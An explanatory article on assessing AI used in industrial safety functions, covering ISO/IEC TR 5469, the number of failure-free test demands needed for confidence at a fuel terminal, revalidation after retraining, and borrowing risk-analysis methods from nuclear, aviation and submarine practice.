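Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective functions such as emergency shutdowns. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is the main international document on using AI in these functions. It is a technical report, which gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a company can't cite it as permission to put AI into a shutdown system.

The guidance covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first class with existing functional safety standards. A small decision tree that an engineer can read from top to bottom might belong to this class, but a large neural network would not. The second class doesn't fit the existing standards, but engineers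 can identify the properties it needs and find methods to show that it has them. No known methods are sufficient for the third class.

ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, came out later in 2024. Adelard considers its principles useful for nuclear sites, although the standard doesn't apply to them directly. Standards committees have been working on ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements.

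The field's failure data are harder to apply to AI than its concepts. Records from a thousand valves help predict how the next valve of the same type will perform, because valves wear out separately and for similar physical reasons. Copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses, so records from a thousand copies provide much less evidence than records from a thousand systems that fail independently.

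### Worked example: 3,000 demands without a failure

A company could try to avoid relying on evidence from other industries by testing its own AI. Suppose it wants to show that an AI safety function fails less than once in 1,000 demands. That rate is the boundary between two reliability levels in IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard.

If the function fails exactly once in 1,000 demands on average, the chance of *n* successes in a row is 0.999ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the company needs enough demands to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

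0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The company therefore needs about 3,000 demands without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. If an overflow threatens the terminal once a year, 3,000 real demands would take 3,000 years to collect, so nearly all the demands would have to be simulated.

The calculation is also valid only if the test demands resemble those in service. For example, the AI might fail once in 10,000 ordinary overflows but once in 50 unusual ones, such as those with a damaged sensor.

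| | Ordinary overflows | Unusual overflows | Overall failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tests | 99% | 1% | 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0003 |
| In service | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.02 ≈ 0.006 |

This AI has about a 41 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests, even though it fails six times as often in service as the company claims. The tests would include only about 30 unusual overflows, and passing all 30 would show only that the AI fails in fewer than about one in ten such cases. Testing it on 3,000 unusual overflows would almost certainly expose the problem, but someone would first have to know which kinds to include.

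Retraining can then invalidate the whole record. Adelard advises that test results apply only to the version tested, and that any change to the data, the model or the training process will probably require complete revalidation. Even changing the order of the training data can significantly change the resulting model. If the supplier retrains the model every month, the company needs 3,000 new demands a month. In many uses of AI, a person has to judge each result, which would take 250 hours a month at five minutes a case.

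Reusing the same test cases saves time, but a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes may produce one that works well mainly on those cases. Freezing the model keeps its record valid for longer, but only until conditions at the plant drift away from those in the tests.

The earlier record still has some value after retraining, because it shows that the supplier has built a reliable model before. But there is no accepted way to decide how much weight to give it when assessing the new version.

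### The case for borrowing methods, and the objection

Some researchers want AI developers to borrow methods from hazardous industries rather than data on failure rates. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers should map the steps that lead from a hazard to harm and estimate how likely and severe each path is. Independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with limits set in advance.

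A review of nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines found that each combines two kinds of analysis. Deterministic analysis requires a design to survive specified events, such as losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely they are. Probabilistic analysis covers as many accident sequences as possible and estimates the likelihood of each. The nuclear industry expanded its use of probabilistic analysis after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, in which equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict.

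The balance between the two varies widely. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, does not accept probability estimates for certification because nobody can verify them. Engineers must provide evidence from observations, measurements or tests. An assessor who applied that rule at the terminal would reject an estimated failure rate for a retrained model and ask for the test results.

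Critics can object that all these methods assume engineers know how a system fails and that it won't change afterwards. Touzet and colleagues concede much of this, accepting that opaque models make firm guarantees difficult, that nobody can list every scenario for a general-purpose AI, and that there is little historical data. They propose continually updating the risk models and investing in AI whose safety developers can prove. Provably safe AI is still a research goal, so it doesn't help a plant that has to decide this year.

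The paper is mainly about advanced general-purpose AI and dangers such as cyberattacks. It probably applies even better to a tool that forecasts tank levels at a fuel terminal, because such a tool can cause harm in far fewer ways than general-purpose AI can.

The objection seems right about calculating the AI's own failure probability, but much weaker against analysing the plant around it. Petrol can escape from the tank in only a limited number of ways, whatever a retrained model does, and engineers understand most of them. They can assume that the AI gives the worst possible output at the worst possible moment, and show that the tank still doesn't overflow. The approach fails where the AI is the only safety function, because its worst output is to do nothing when the petrol reaches the top.

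### Shared data that would settle the question

Researchers could measure whether evidence carries over from one industry to another if companies shared records of AI errors across sectors. EASA encourages aviation authorities to share lessons internationally, especially where they have suppliers or systems in common. Nuclear plants, chemical works and offshore operators would have to join in and use the same definitions. Each record would need the model version, the conditions at the time, and who or what caught the error. Companies would also have to report how much they used the AI.

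Researchers could then use one industry's data to predict results in another and check the prediction. Suppose air traffic controllers accept 20 per cent of wrong AI advice, and researchers predict that control-room operators will do the same. If operators actually accept 30 per cent, researchers would need about 290 cases of wrong advice from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A single plant is unlikely to collect that many, but several industries together could.

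Shared data could also show how far a model's test record still applies after retraining. An independent body could keep a secret set of dangerous test cases and run them before and after each update to find any that only the old version handled correctly. If 59 updates in a row produced no such case, assessors could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 20 similar updates would (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). They could then reasonably give some weight to the old version's record when assessing the new one. If a quarter of the updates produced such a case, a plant should treat every retrained model as untested.
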